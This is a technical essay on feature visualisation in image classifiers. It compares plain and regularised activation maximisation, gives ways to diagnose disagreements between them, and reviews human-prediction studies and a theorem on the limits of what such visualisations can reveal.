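It is more useful to define disagreement between two visualisations of a unit by the predictions they lead to than by how they look. A plain image and a regularised image of the same unit almost always look different, but two pictures of dog fur can differ in colour and layout and still lead a viewer to expect the same photographs to activate the unit. Two visualisations disagree, for a given set of test images, if they lead a reader to different answers about which image in a pair will activate the unit more. The share of pairs with different answers measures how much they disagree. Barring ties, running the network on those pairs shows which answer is right in each.

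The result depends on the test images. Two visualisations may lead to the same predictions for photographs and opposite ones for drawn textures.

### An example with two right answers

Suppose an image consists of a broad pattern of strength u and a fine pattern of strength v, with u² + v² at most 1, and a unit computes u + 3v. The activation is highest when (u, v) points in the same direction as the weights (1, 3), so plain activation maximisation gives u = 0.32 and v = 0.95, with an activation of √10, or about 3.16. A viewer would conclude that the unit detects the fine pattern.

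Random shifts of up to 16 pixels multiply the effect of a very broad wave by about 0.99 and that of a pattern that alternates every pixel by 1/17. The search then maximises 0.99u + (3/17)v and gives about u = 0.98 and v = 0.18. A viewer would now conclude that the unit detects the broad pattern.

| Image | Activation without shifts | Average activation with shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (0.32, 0.95) | 3.16 | 0.48 |
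| Regularised (0.98, 0.18) | 1.51 | 1.01 |

Each image scores higher than the other on the measure that its own search used. Both results are correct, because the plain image is the permitted image that activates the unit most, and the regularised image is the one with the highest average activation under random shifts. Scoring both images on both measures is therefore a good first check on a real unit. If one image scores lower on both, its search has failed to find a good optimum.

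The two images still lead to different predictions. Suppose photograph A has u = 0.6 and v = 0.1, and photograph B has u = 0.2 and v = 0.3. Someone who has seen only the regularised image would expect A to activate the unit more, while someone who has seen only the plain one would expect B to. A's activation is 0.9 and B's is 1.1, so the prediction from the plain image is correct.

But the plain image would be a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs with little fine detail. If u and v vary independently across photographs, with standard deviations σᵤ and σᵥ, the variance of the activation is σᵤ² + 9σᵥ². With σᵤ = 0.3 and σᵥ = 0.02, the broad pattern accounts for 96% of the variance, although its weight is a third as large. With σᵥ = 0.2, the broad pattern accounts for 20%. Which image predicts better depends on the photographs as well as the unit, and neither search uses the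 photographs.

### Different objectives, layers or settings

Sometimes the two results differ only because the searches had slightly different targets, which is common when the images come from different papers. One may show a neuron and the other a channel, or one may use a logit and the other a probability.

Even a small change to the objective can matter. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* maximises the predicted activation of one brain region minus the average over the rest of the cortex. It subtracts the average because maximising the target alone tended to produce images that activated many regions at once. Even so, its image for the visual area V3 had a higher predicted activation in the neighbouring area V4 (0.251) than in V3 (0.179), so it would be misleading to read the image as what V3 in particular responds to. Recording the predicted activation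 of neighbouring units as well as the target reveals this problem.

A researcher can find out which setting causes the disagreement by changing one at a time. Lucid can turn transformations, Fourier coordinates and colour decorrelation on or off separately, which gives eight combinations. Running all eight from the same seed shows which change turns one picture into the other.

The two searches may also reach different activations. Comparing images at equal activation, as Zhou and colleagues did, removes this difference. In the two-pattern example, a plain search that starts from a blank image and stops at an activation of 1.51 gives u = 0.15 and v = 0.45. The fine pattern still dominates, so the plain search's higher activation doesn't explain the disagreement.

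### Different local optima

Two searches with the same objective can produce different images for the same unit because they end at different local optima. Searching in Fourier coordinates changes which optimum a given starting point leads to.

If each search is repeated with several new seeds and the images differ as much between seeds as between methods, there is no reason to attribute the difference to the method. The TRIBE v2 study used five seeds for each of seven brain regions. Within each region, the layout changed but the kind of image did not. For instance, all the images for an area that responds to motion showed streaks. (The authors had replaced one of the five images for the face area with the clearest face their method had produced.) Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out an effect of the regulariser, because all the runs share it.

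A stronger check starts the plain search from the finished regularised image. In the two-pattern example, the plain objective has only one optimum, so the search returns to u = 0.32 and v = 0.95, and the disagreement must come from the change in objective. If the search stayed at the regularised image, that image would be a second optimum of the plain objective.

The result is less clear in real networks, because a plain search can nearly always raise the activation by adding faint noise, as Engstrom and colleagues found when they started from photographs. It therefore helps to blur the images from before and after the search and compare their broad shapes. If the shapes remain, the gradient did not strongly favour removing them.

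### A real preference for fine detail

The regulariser may have removed something the unit was trained to detect. Varying its strength gives some indication of whether it has. Suppose the regulariser multiplies the effect of the fine pattern by c and leaves the broad pattern alone. The table compares the original unit with one whose weights are reversed. In both cases, the activation is measured on the finished image without the regulariser.

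| c | Image for u + 3v | Activation | Image for 3u + v | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32, 0.95 | 3.16 | 0.95, 0.32 | 3.16 |
| 1/3 | 0.71, 0.71 | 2.83 | 0.99, 0.11 | 3.09 |
| 1/17 | 0.98, 0.17 | 1.51 | 1.00, 0.02 | 3.02 |

Both units end up with a picture of the broad pattern, but the first loses half its activation and the second loses less than 5%. Only the recorded activations show this difference. A researcher using a penalty can make the same comparison by varying λ.

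A steep fall shows that fine detail can activate the unit strongly, but not that it does so in photographs. A researcher can test this by blurring photographs that activate the unit and measuring how much the activation drops. In the example, removing the fine pattern from photograph A lowers the unit's activation from 0.9 to 0.6. Blurred photographs are unusual inputs, so the test should include other units from the same layer for comparison.

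Regularisation doesn't always hide a preference for fine detail. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units in GoogLeNet's mixed3a layer that respond where fine texture gives way to something smoother, such as a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. The units' feature visualisations showed this contrast clearly, even with a diversity term.

The article confirms the interpretation in two other ways. First, it uses drawn test images with different frequencies on the two sides, and finds that each unit responds to a limited range of orientations. Second, it examines the weights from an earlier layer. These come mainly from two groups of units, one for high-frequency textures and one for low-frequency textures, and have opposite signs on the two sides. The "high" frequencies were still fairly coarse, since the shortest wavelength used to test the two groups was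 a tenth of the image's width. A preference for detail only two or three pixels wide would be much easier for a regulariser to erase.

### Structure supplied by the regulariser

The opposite error is to attribute to the unit something that came from the method. The penalty or parameterisation may have produced the smooth shading, typical colours or soft blotches in a picture, regardless of what the unit responds to.

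One control is to visualise an untrained network. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) includes images for a vision transformer with random weights alongside those for trained models, to check that the patterns come from what the models learned. Patterns that also appear in the random network's images can't be evidence of learning. They may come from the architecture or the regulariser, and this control doesn't separate the two.

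Comparing regularisers can help show whether a shape comes from the unit or from the method. A shape that appears with total variation, random transformations and MACO's fixed frequency magnitudes is more likely to come from the unit, because these methods favour different kinds of image. If it appears with only one of them, it may come from that method. This check can miss a bias that all three share, such as their tendency to suppress fine noise.

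The researcher's choice of settings is another, less visible source of structure in the images. A separate essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems, also headed *Feature Visualization*, points out that researchers adjust their methods until the images make sense to them, and compares this with trying different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. Readable pictures therefore can't confirm that a network has learned readable features unless the researcher fixed the settings in advance. A simple remedy is to choose the settings on one group of units and report the images for another.

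### Several facets or several features

When a unit responds to several things, the two methods can each find a different one. Unit 55 in GoogLeNet's mixed4e layer responds to cats, foxes and cars, so one method could produce a cat and the other a car, and both would be right. Adding a diversity term or comparing which inputs from the previous layer activate the unit in each image can test for this. Rerunning with different random seeds may not be enough, since restarts often converge on the same facet.

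It is harder to tell whether a readable shape and a noisy texture are separate features or parts of the same one. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of fine pattern that classifiers use. One kind looks meaningless by itself but is entangled with patterns that people can recognise. The other is an artefact of the dataset and is unconnected to the recognisable patterns. With the first kind, the plain and regularised images may show different parts of one response.

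A researcher can help distinguish these possibilities by measuring the unit's activation on three images, which show the broad pattern alone, the fine pattern alone, and the two together.

| Test image | Unit P | Unit Q |
|---|---|---|
| Broad pattern alone | 4 | 4 |
| Fine pattern alone | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 9 |

The two patterns contribute independently to unit P. In unit Q, the fine pattern matters only when the broad one is present, which suggests that both belong to the same feature and the fine pattern is a detail of it. This comparison should use each unit's values from before the network sets negative sums to zero, because otherwise a unit with a high threshold could look like Q even if it just adds its inputs.

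### The case for trusting the plain image

The main argument for the plain image is that nobody added anything to it by hand. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* says that visualisation establishes a causal link because every pixel that differs from the starting noise changed to make the neuron activate more strongly. The article says this about regularised images, but it applies better to plain ones, because with a penalty a pixel may also change to lower the penalty.

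Plain activation maximisation also depends on human choices, since someone has to choose the norm limit, the optimiser and the number of steps. Adam, for example, starts in an especially noisy direction. A pixel change that raised the activation early in the run may have no effect on the finished image's activation, because the other pixels have changed too. Replacing parts of the finished image with grey and measuring the activation again shows which parts still matter.

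It matters more whether the network also uses these patterns on photographs. Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers only on such patterns, and the classifiers worked on real images, so at least some of the patterns carry real information about the class. They conclude that as long as models rely on these features, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. On that view, a better visualisation method isn't enough, and the network has to be trained differently.

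Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, challenged this by testing whether the patterns are useful outside ordinary supervised training. They made two versions of Tiny-ImageNet, one with mainly non-robust patterns and one with mainly robust ones. They trained networks on each version in several ways, then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned. The scores below are accuracies relative to training on the original images.

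| Training method | Robust patterns | Non-robust patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with class labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive, matching altered copies of an image | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion, removing noise from images | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues call the non-robust patterns shortcuts that work for one way of training. This weakens the claim that these patterns are important features of the visual world, but it is much weaker evidence that a supervised classifier ignores them. Someone who wants to understand one unit in such a classifier needs to know whether the network uses the patterns. If it does, a faithful visualisation should show them.

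Some noise may still be specific to one set of weights. Crawford and colleagues measured how much an adversarial change altered the average prediction of four other networks, and divided the result by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the prediction shifts about as much as it would for a real change of class, and a value near 0 means it barely shifts.

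The same test would work for a plain image of a class output. It is harder to apply to a hidden unit because networks trained from different seeds don't store their features in the same channels. A researcher would first have to find the matching unit in each network, for example by comparing activations on a set of photographs.

### The case for trusting the regularised image

Supporters of regularisation argue that it discards inputs the network never receives. *Feature Visualization* describes the unwanted patterns as a kind of cheating, a way to activate neurons that doesn't occur in real life. It also acknowledges that weak regularisation avoids misleading correlations but is less connected to how people use the network, while strong regularisation gives more realistic images but may bring those correlations back.

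The essay on readable images describes the claim that such patterns don't occur in photographs as unproven, and the results of Ilyas and colleagues suggest that it is false for some patterns. Whether it holds probably also varies between networks. *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (Garity, Fel and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 150 vision models and found that the more advanced ones relied more on low frequencies. Suppressing fine detail may therefore discard less of what those models use. Plain images of them won't necessarily be cleaner, though, because a network can respond strongly to noise that has little influence on its decisions about photographs.

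Regularised images are also inputs that the network never receives outside visualisation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, trained a small classifier to tell them from natural images with 99.49% accuracy. They built this classifier into GoogLeNet so that a unit could, for example, respond to feathers in photographs but produce a picture of a donut when visualised. When they did this for the whole last layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

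They also altered a layer of ResNet-50 without using a classifier, by adding filters that stay at zero for natural images but become active at the much higher activations that visualisations reach. All 512 units in the layer then gave nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

These networks were deliberately rigged, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet. If a picture made for the "cat" output shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity of the activations in each layer with a rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In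 the middle of the network, a picture made for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of aeroplanes as to photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third.

This is strong evidence against taking the 2017 images as typical inputs. It doesn't show that plain images are more typical, because they would need the same test. It also covers only class outputs, where the target is the last layer and the optimiser can affect many earlier layers. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since an image can have strange colours and still show a cat. The mismatch in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, is harder to dismiss as harmless.

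Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. That advice seems right for both kinds of image.

### Testing a stated hypothesis

If two images suggest different accounts of a unit, a researcher can treat each account as a hypothesis and make new images to test it. It helps to be precise about the hypothesis, because "this unit detects curves" might involve several claims, which Nick Cammarata and colleagues separate in *Curve Detectors*. Causality means the unit responds to the curve itself and not to something that tends to appear with curves. Generality means it responds to many kinds of curve, and purity means it has no other meaningful function.

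"Curve Detectors" measured how units in GoogLeNet responded to drawings of curves with different orientations and radii. The drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. To test whether the units respond to any shape with lines in the right orientation, the paper also used drawings of angles that were gradually rounded into curves. Activation rose as the angles became rounder.

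The drawings also showed that tiny changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues suspect that changing individual pixels could exploit the units even more. A unit can therefore be a genuine curve detector and still produce a noisy image under plain activation maximisation.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, automated this kind of test. Their hypotheses come from dataset examples, but the same procedure would work for a hypothesis suggested by a visualisation:

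1. Keep only units whose strongest responses stand out, by comparing the 99th percentile of each unit's activations with the median.
2. Take the 20 images that activate the unit most, crop them to the region responsible, and group similar crops.
3. Use CLIP to choose the two phrases from a fixed list that best match each group.
4. Give each phrase to an image generator, and measure how many of the new images activate the unit more than 99% of ordinary images do.

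The activation rate is the share in the last step. For unit 162 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards", which had an activation rate of 0.26, and "curly dense coat", which had a rate of 0.98. Ji and colleagues accepted the second phrase and rejected the first. But an ordinary image would pass the threshold only 1% of the time, and 0.26 is 26 times that rate. "Small round beards" therefore probably describes something related to what the unit detects, or something that often appears with it. For instance, the generator may draw curly-coated dogs when asked for beards.

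On a ResNet-50, the method's average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of this gap arises because the procedure discards hypotheses with below-average rates and then recalculates the average. Without the verification step, the rate was 73%. The rate was also lower for a network trained on satellite images (75%) than for one trained on ordinary scenes (84%), probably because the generator's pictures didn't look much like satellite images.

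A high activation rate doesn't show that the unit affects the network's decisions. To test for such an effect, Ji and colleagues switched off a ResNet-50 unit that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Accuracy fell most for cats and related animals, as would be expected if the network used the unit to recognise them.

This method can't test the two kinds of visualisation equally well, because the hypothesis has to be a phrase that an image generator understands. "Curly dense coat" works, but no phrase describes the noise in an image made by plain activation maximisation. To test that fine pattern, a researcher would have to add it directly to photographs at a realistic strength, then compare its effect with that of equally strong noise with the same frequencies but random phases. If only the original pattern raises the activation, the unit is responding to the pattern's arrangement and not just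 to fine detail.

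## How well the images predict responses to ordinary images

A visualisation helps someone understand a unit if it lets them predict how the unit responds to photographs. Researchers have tested this with people several times, comparing synthetic images with dataset examples or with no images. The synthetic images were all regularised, and most came from the 2017 recipe, so the results don't show how well people could predict responses using plain activation maximisation.

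### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested channels of GoogLeNet. On each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one that activated the channel very strongly and one very weakly, and had to pick the one that activated it more. Reference images appeared on either side, nine that activated the channel strongly and nine weakly. These were synthetic images from the 2017 recipe in one condition and dataset examples in another. A third condition had no reference images.

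The ten people in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with dataset examples. Without references, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. If people either know the answer or guess, a score of 82% means they knew it on 64% of trials, since guessing on the other 36% adds 18 points. The same calculation gives 84% for dataset examples. When they chose correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with dataset examples.

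A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images.

| Reference images | Synthetic | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

Articles often show a single synthetic image per unit, but people given only one scored just 14 points above chance. With the full set of references, the score for synthetic images was ten points lower than in the first experiment, so the size of the gap between synthetic images and dataset examples is uncertain. Both experts and lay people consistently did better with dataset examples, including on channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations.

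Dataset examples have an advantage in this task because the photographs that people choose between are also extreme dataset examples. If a channel detects snouts, the photographs that activate it most probably all show dogs. A participant can then pick the photograph of a dog without knowing that the snout matters. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. That is a fair defence of using the test to measure prediction, but a correct choice doesn't show that the participant knows what causes the activation.

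*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) makes a related objection, that participants could get some trials right just by rejecting the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. In one trial, these references made it obvious that the unit was not a corn detector, although it was hard to say what the strongly activating images had in common. The paper describes a control experiment that replaces the strongly activating references with uninformative images. If the task measured only how well people understand the feature, participants should then score 50%. This objection affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between dataset examples and synthetic images, since dataset examples also did better when Borowski and colleagues showed no weakly activating references.

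### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which matching whole scenes doesn't help. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a plain 90 × 90 pixel square covering part of it. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to snouts should choose the copy in which the snout is still visible.

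The 2017 article's main argument for synthetic images was that they isolate the causes of an activation. If that helps people, they should predict responses to ordinary images better from synthetic images than from dataset examples. Each of the experiment's 323 crowdworkers saw only one kind of reference.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | about 68% |
| Dataset examples, a mixture of both, or dataset examples blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |
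| None | 60% |

Only the group without references differed significantly from the others, so the experiment gives no evidence that synthetic images convey causes better than dataset examples. But dataset examples also lost the advantage they had in the first task, which fits the idea that part of that advantage came from matching scenes.

All the scores were low. A rule that picks the copy in which the square hides less of the main object scores 63%, and so does a rule that picks the copy in which the square covers a more uniform area. People shown synthetic images scored only about five points higher than these rules, which ignore the unit. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the two researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers.

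The task may also be too coarse to reveal precise knowledge. In a 224 × 224 image, the square covers about 16% of the area, so it often can't hide an eye without hiding much of the face. People did better when the difference in activation between the two copies was larger. A few channels were much easier than the rest, such as one that seemed to respond to yellow and black.

### Why MACO helped and the 2017 recipe apparently didn't

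Fel and colleagues adapted the covering task to compare the 2017 recipe with their own method, MACO. They analysed the answers of 174 people, after excluding 17 who did significantly worse than chance. One group saw images from the 2017 recipe, one saw MACO images with transparency, one saw MACO images without it, and one saw no images. Each person answered 57 questions about 19 class outputs in VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT.

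The results are differences in log-odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A difference of 0.69 doubles the odds. The value for the 2017 recipe below comes from subtracting one published difference from another. The last column shows what each difference would mean if people without images were right 60% of the time, as in the 2021 experiment.

| Images shown | Log-odds compared with no images | Correct, if 60% without images |
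|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipe | 0.26 | 66% |
| MACO with transparency | 0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without transparency | 0.92 | 79% |

Both versions of MACO were significantly better than either no images or the 2017 recipe. The 2017 recipe was not significantly better than no images, and Fel and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help people understand deeper models.

That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. The published comparisons between groups have standard errors of about 0.13, so a difference of 0.26 is about two standard errors. The correction for comparing four groups requires roughly 2.6. In the 2021 experiment, the rise from 60% to 68% corresponds to a log-odds difference of about 0.35. The two studies therefore gave similar estimates for the 2017 recipe, although only one of them reached statistical significance. (The comparison is approximate, because the later study also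 adjusted for differences between people and classes.)

MACO's larger effect is probably due more to the units tested. A participant who recognises a peacock in a visualisation of the "peacock" output knows which part of the photograph must stay visible. Hidden channels rarely correspond to anything so obvious in a photograph. Görgün and colleagues used a similar task for nine hidden units, and MACO beat Fourier images by only two percentage points.

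The position of the squares also differed. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed them as in 2021, and people without images were right 83% of the time. The square that left the activation highest had often landed on the background, so the answer was obvious. They moved it onto another object or another part of the same object. Knowing the class then matters more, because if a photograph shows a dog beside a boot, a participant without images can't tell which of the two the unit responds to.

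The networks may also have contributed, since researchers had tuned the 2017 settings mainly for GoogLeNet, which this study didn't include. People found the ViT hardest to predict, but that result combines all four groups, including the one without images, so it may partly reflect harder photographs. Letting each method's benefit vary between networks didn't improve the statistical model enough to justify the added complexity. The study therefore provides little evidence that MACO's advantage is greater on newer networks. No group saw dataset examples, so the study can't show whether MACO's images are more useful than photographs.

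### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again used the task of choosing between two photographs in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They tested 767 units in nine networks, which differed in size, design and training data, and analysed 76,000 responses. People shown dataset examples chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

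Dataset examples helped people more than synthetic images did on all seven networks for which the researchers made both. They left the two ViTs out of this comparison because the usual method didn't produce coherent images for them. For the other networks, they increased the diversity term only as long as the synthetic images activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph, so weak activation can't explain the poor results. People did significantly better with synthetic images of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those of an ordinary one, but dataset examples were still far more helpful.

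Confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when people saw dataset examples, but for two networks at most when they saw synthetic images. People therefore often couldn't tell when a synthetic image had misled them, and ratings of how clear images look, like those in the 2026 comparison of diffusion sampling with MACO, can't replace testing how well the images predict responses.

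The photographs in these trials produced extreme activations. For each unit, the strongly activating dataset examples came from the top 180 of about 1.28 million photographs, and the strongly activating photograph in each pair came from the next 20. Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for two networks by taking the pairs from around the 99th percentile of activation and the corresponding low end. A photograph at the 99th percentile ranks roughly 12,800th and still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the photographs do. People's scores fell close to chance with synthetic images and also dropped sharply with dataset examples.

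The researchers considered whether the less extreme photographs might activate the units for a different reason. They found a smooth decline with no separate peak of very high activations, and concluded that a unit should behave similarly across this range. But what the unit responds to could still change along a smooth decline. The tennis feature described earlier mostly produced court markings at low activations and balls at high ones, so someone who had seen only the balls might not expect an empty court to activate it.

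Images that strongly activate a feature can also be a poor guide to what inhibits it. In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), participants saw photographs that strongly activated a feature and had to identify another such photograph and one that strongly inhibited the feature. They could work out what inhibited features in early layers but not in later ones. The experiment used only photographs, so the difficulty isn't specific to synthetic images.

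### Do visualisations and photographs activate the same neurons?

People may do worse with synthetic images because the network processes them differently from photographs. In the check described in the previous section, Geirhos and colleagues found almost no class-specific similarity between GoogLeNet's class visualisations and photographs in the first two thirds of the layers. The score for each layer is (v − b)/(a − b), where v is the average rank correlation between the activations for a visualisation and for a photograph of its class, a is the average for two photographs of the same class, and b is the average for two photographs of different classes. A score near 0 means that v is close to b, so the activations can still be correlated. If a = 0.40, b = 0.30 and v = 0.31, for instance, the score is 0.1.

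The test covered ten randomly chosen classes, with ten visualisations of each, and used only photographs that the network classified correctly. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

To check whether any unusual input would score badly, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated a and b for photographs from two other collections. One contains new photographs of the ImageNet classes, and the other contains only objects from outside those classes. In both, photographs of the same class still activated the network much more similarly than visualisations and ImageNet photographs did, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore cannot explain the result by itself, although visualisations may differ from the training photographs more than either collection does.

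The researchers suggest this mismatch could explain why people predict better with dataset examples. This explanation is tentative because the check covered class outputs of one network, whereas Borowski and colleagues tested hidden channels. A high score also does not prove that a visualisation is accurate. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and its visualisation shows a realistic cow standing on grass. The picture would pass the check, but a viewer might conclude that the unit detects cows.

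### What the highest and lowest points reveal about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether any visualisation based on maximising activation could guarantee good predictions. They proved that it can't unless the viewer already knows a great deal about the unit. The proof has four premises:

1. An image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit is a function f that turns the image into an activation between 0 and 1.
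2. The search works perfectly. It returns the images with the lowest and highest activations, together with those two activations, m and M.
3. A viewer may use any rule to turn this information into a prediction of f(x) for every image x.
4. The error of a rule is its largest error on any image.

Always predicting the midpoint, (m + M)/2, gives an error of at most (M − m)/2 without using the two images. By the theorem, no other rule has a better guarantee, because for any rule and any unit f, there is another unit with the same two images and activations for which the rule's error is at least (M − m)/2.

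A one-dimensional example shows why. Let x be the contrast of a striped pattern, from 0 for plain grey to 1 for full contrast. Unit A computes max(0, 2x − 1) and unit B computes min(1, 2x).

| Contrast x | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For both units, a search can return plain grey as the minimum, with an activation of 0, and full-contrast stripes as the maximum, with an activation of 1. (Each unit also has a flat stretch where other images tie with one of these, but a very slight slope would remove the ties and hardly change the other values.) For stripes at half contrast, A's activation is 0 and B's is 1. A viewer who sees only these two images can't tell whether the activation at half contrast will be closer to the minimum or the maximum, and any single prediction will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one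 of the units.

Small neural networks can compute both A and B, so it doesn't help to know that f is a neural network. It also doesn't help to know that activation never falls as contrast rises, because that is true of both.

Convexity is a stronger assumption. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Unit B isn't convex, but unit A and the straight line f(x) = x both are, and they have the same minimum and maximum. At half contrast, A's activation is 0 and the line's is 0.5, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them. The theorem guarantees an error of at least a quarter of the range for convex functions. In this example the error can be almost twice that, because a unit that stays at 0 until x = 0.9 and then rises steeply to 1 differs from the straight line by 0.9 at that point, which forces an error of at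 least 0.45 for one of the two.

The two extremes determine a linear function of one input, because only one straight line passes through two points. With two pixels, p and q, they may not determine even a linear function. For example, p and 1 − q both reach their minimum of 0 at p = 0, q = 1 and their maximum of 1 at p = 1, q = 0. If both pixels are white (p = q = 1), the first function gives 1 and the second gives 0.

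A regulariser can remove this ambiguity, as Geirhos and colleagues note. If the search subtracts twice the squared distance from mid-grey, where p = q = 0.5, it returns p = 0.75, q = 0.5 for the first unit and p = 0.5, q = 0.25 for the second. Each image differs from grey only in the pixel that its unit uses. A norm limit, which plain activation maximisation may include, also removes the ambiguity for linear units. Neither approach solves the problem for nonlinear units in general. A penalty or random transformations change which image the search returns, but one optimum still leaves most of the function undetermined.

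A limit on how quickly the activation can change also helps. Units A and B both rise by 2 for each unit of contrast. If a viewer knew that the activation could rise by at most 1 per unit of contrast, the straight line would be the only possibility. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to small changes, which may partly explain why synthetic images of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 were more helpful in 2023.

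Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 84 GoogLeNet units from that experiment. They started searches from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from step to step. People tended to predict a unit's responses better when the gradient turned less at the beginning of the search (a rank correlation of −0.36). A measure of how far the whole path strayed from a straight line was almost uncorrelated with people's scores (0.02), so the results only weakly support the idea that simpler units are easier to understand.

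### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that every unit has a misleading counterpart, but not that training is likely to produce one. It also judges a rule by its largest error on any possible image, whereas a researcher may care more about the average error on photographs. So it doesn't conflict with the 82% that people achieved with synthetic images. Their way of reading the images may suit many of the units that networks actually learn.

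Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but point out that a viewer has no known way to tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. Their counterexamples are also simple functions that a network could easily learn. They rigged networks so that the visualisations didn't match the networks' behaviour on photographs, which shows that visualisations can mislead at least when someone intends them to. We don't know how often ordinary training causes the same problem, and finding out would require a much better understanding of which functions networks tend to learn.

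The argument also applies to dataset examples, because two units can have the same ten strongest photographs and respond quite differently to an eleventh. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images. The case for photographs comes from the experiments with people, in which photographs worked clearly better than synthetic images on one task and about as well on the other.

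Geirhos and colleagues still endorse visualisations for exploration, but recommend combining them with other methods, including dataset examples. Their theorem also suggests recording activations between the two extremes. A single measurement at half contrast would distinguish unit A from unit B, which even perfect searches for the maximum could not do. For a real unit, a researcher could show photographs from several levels of activation alongside the synthetic image, then test the resulting predictions on photographs not selected for extreme activation.
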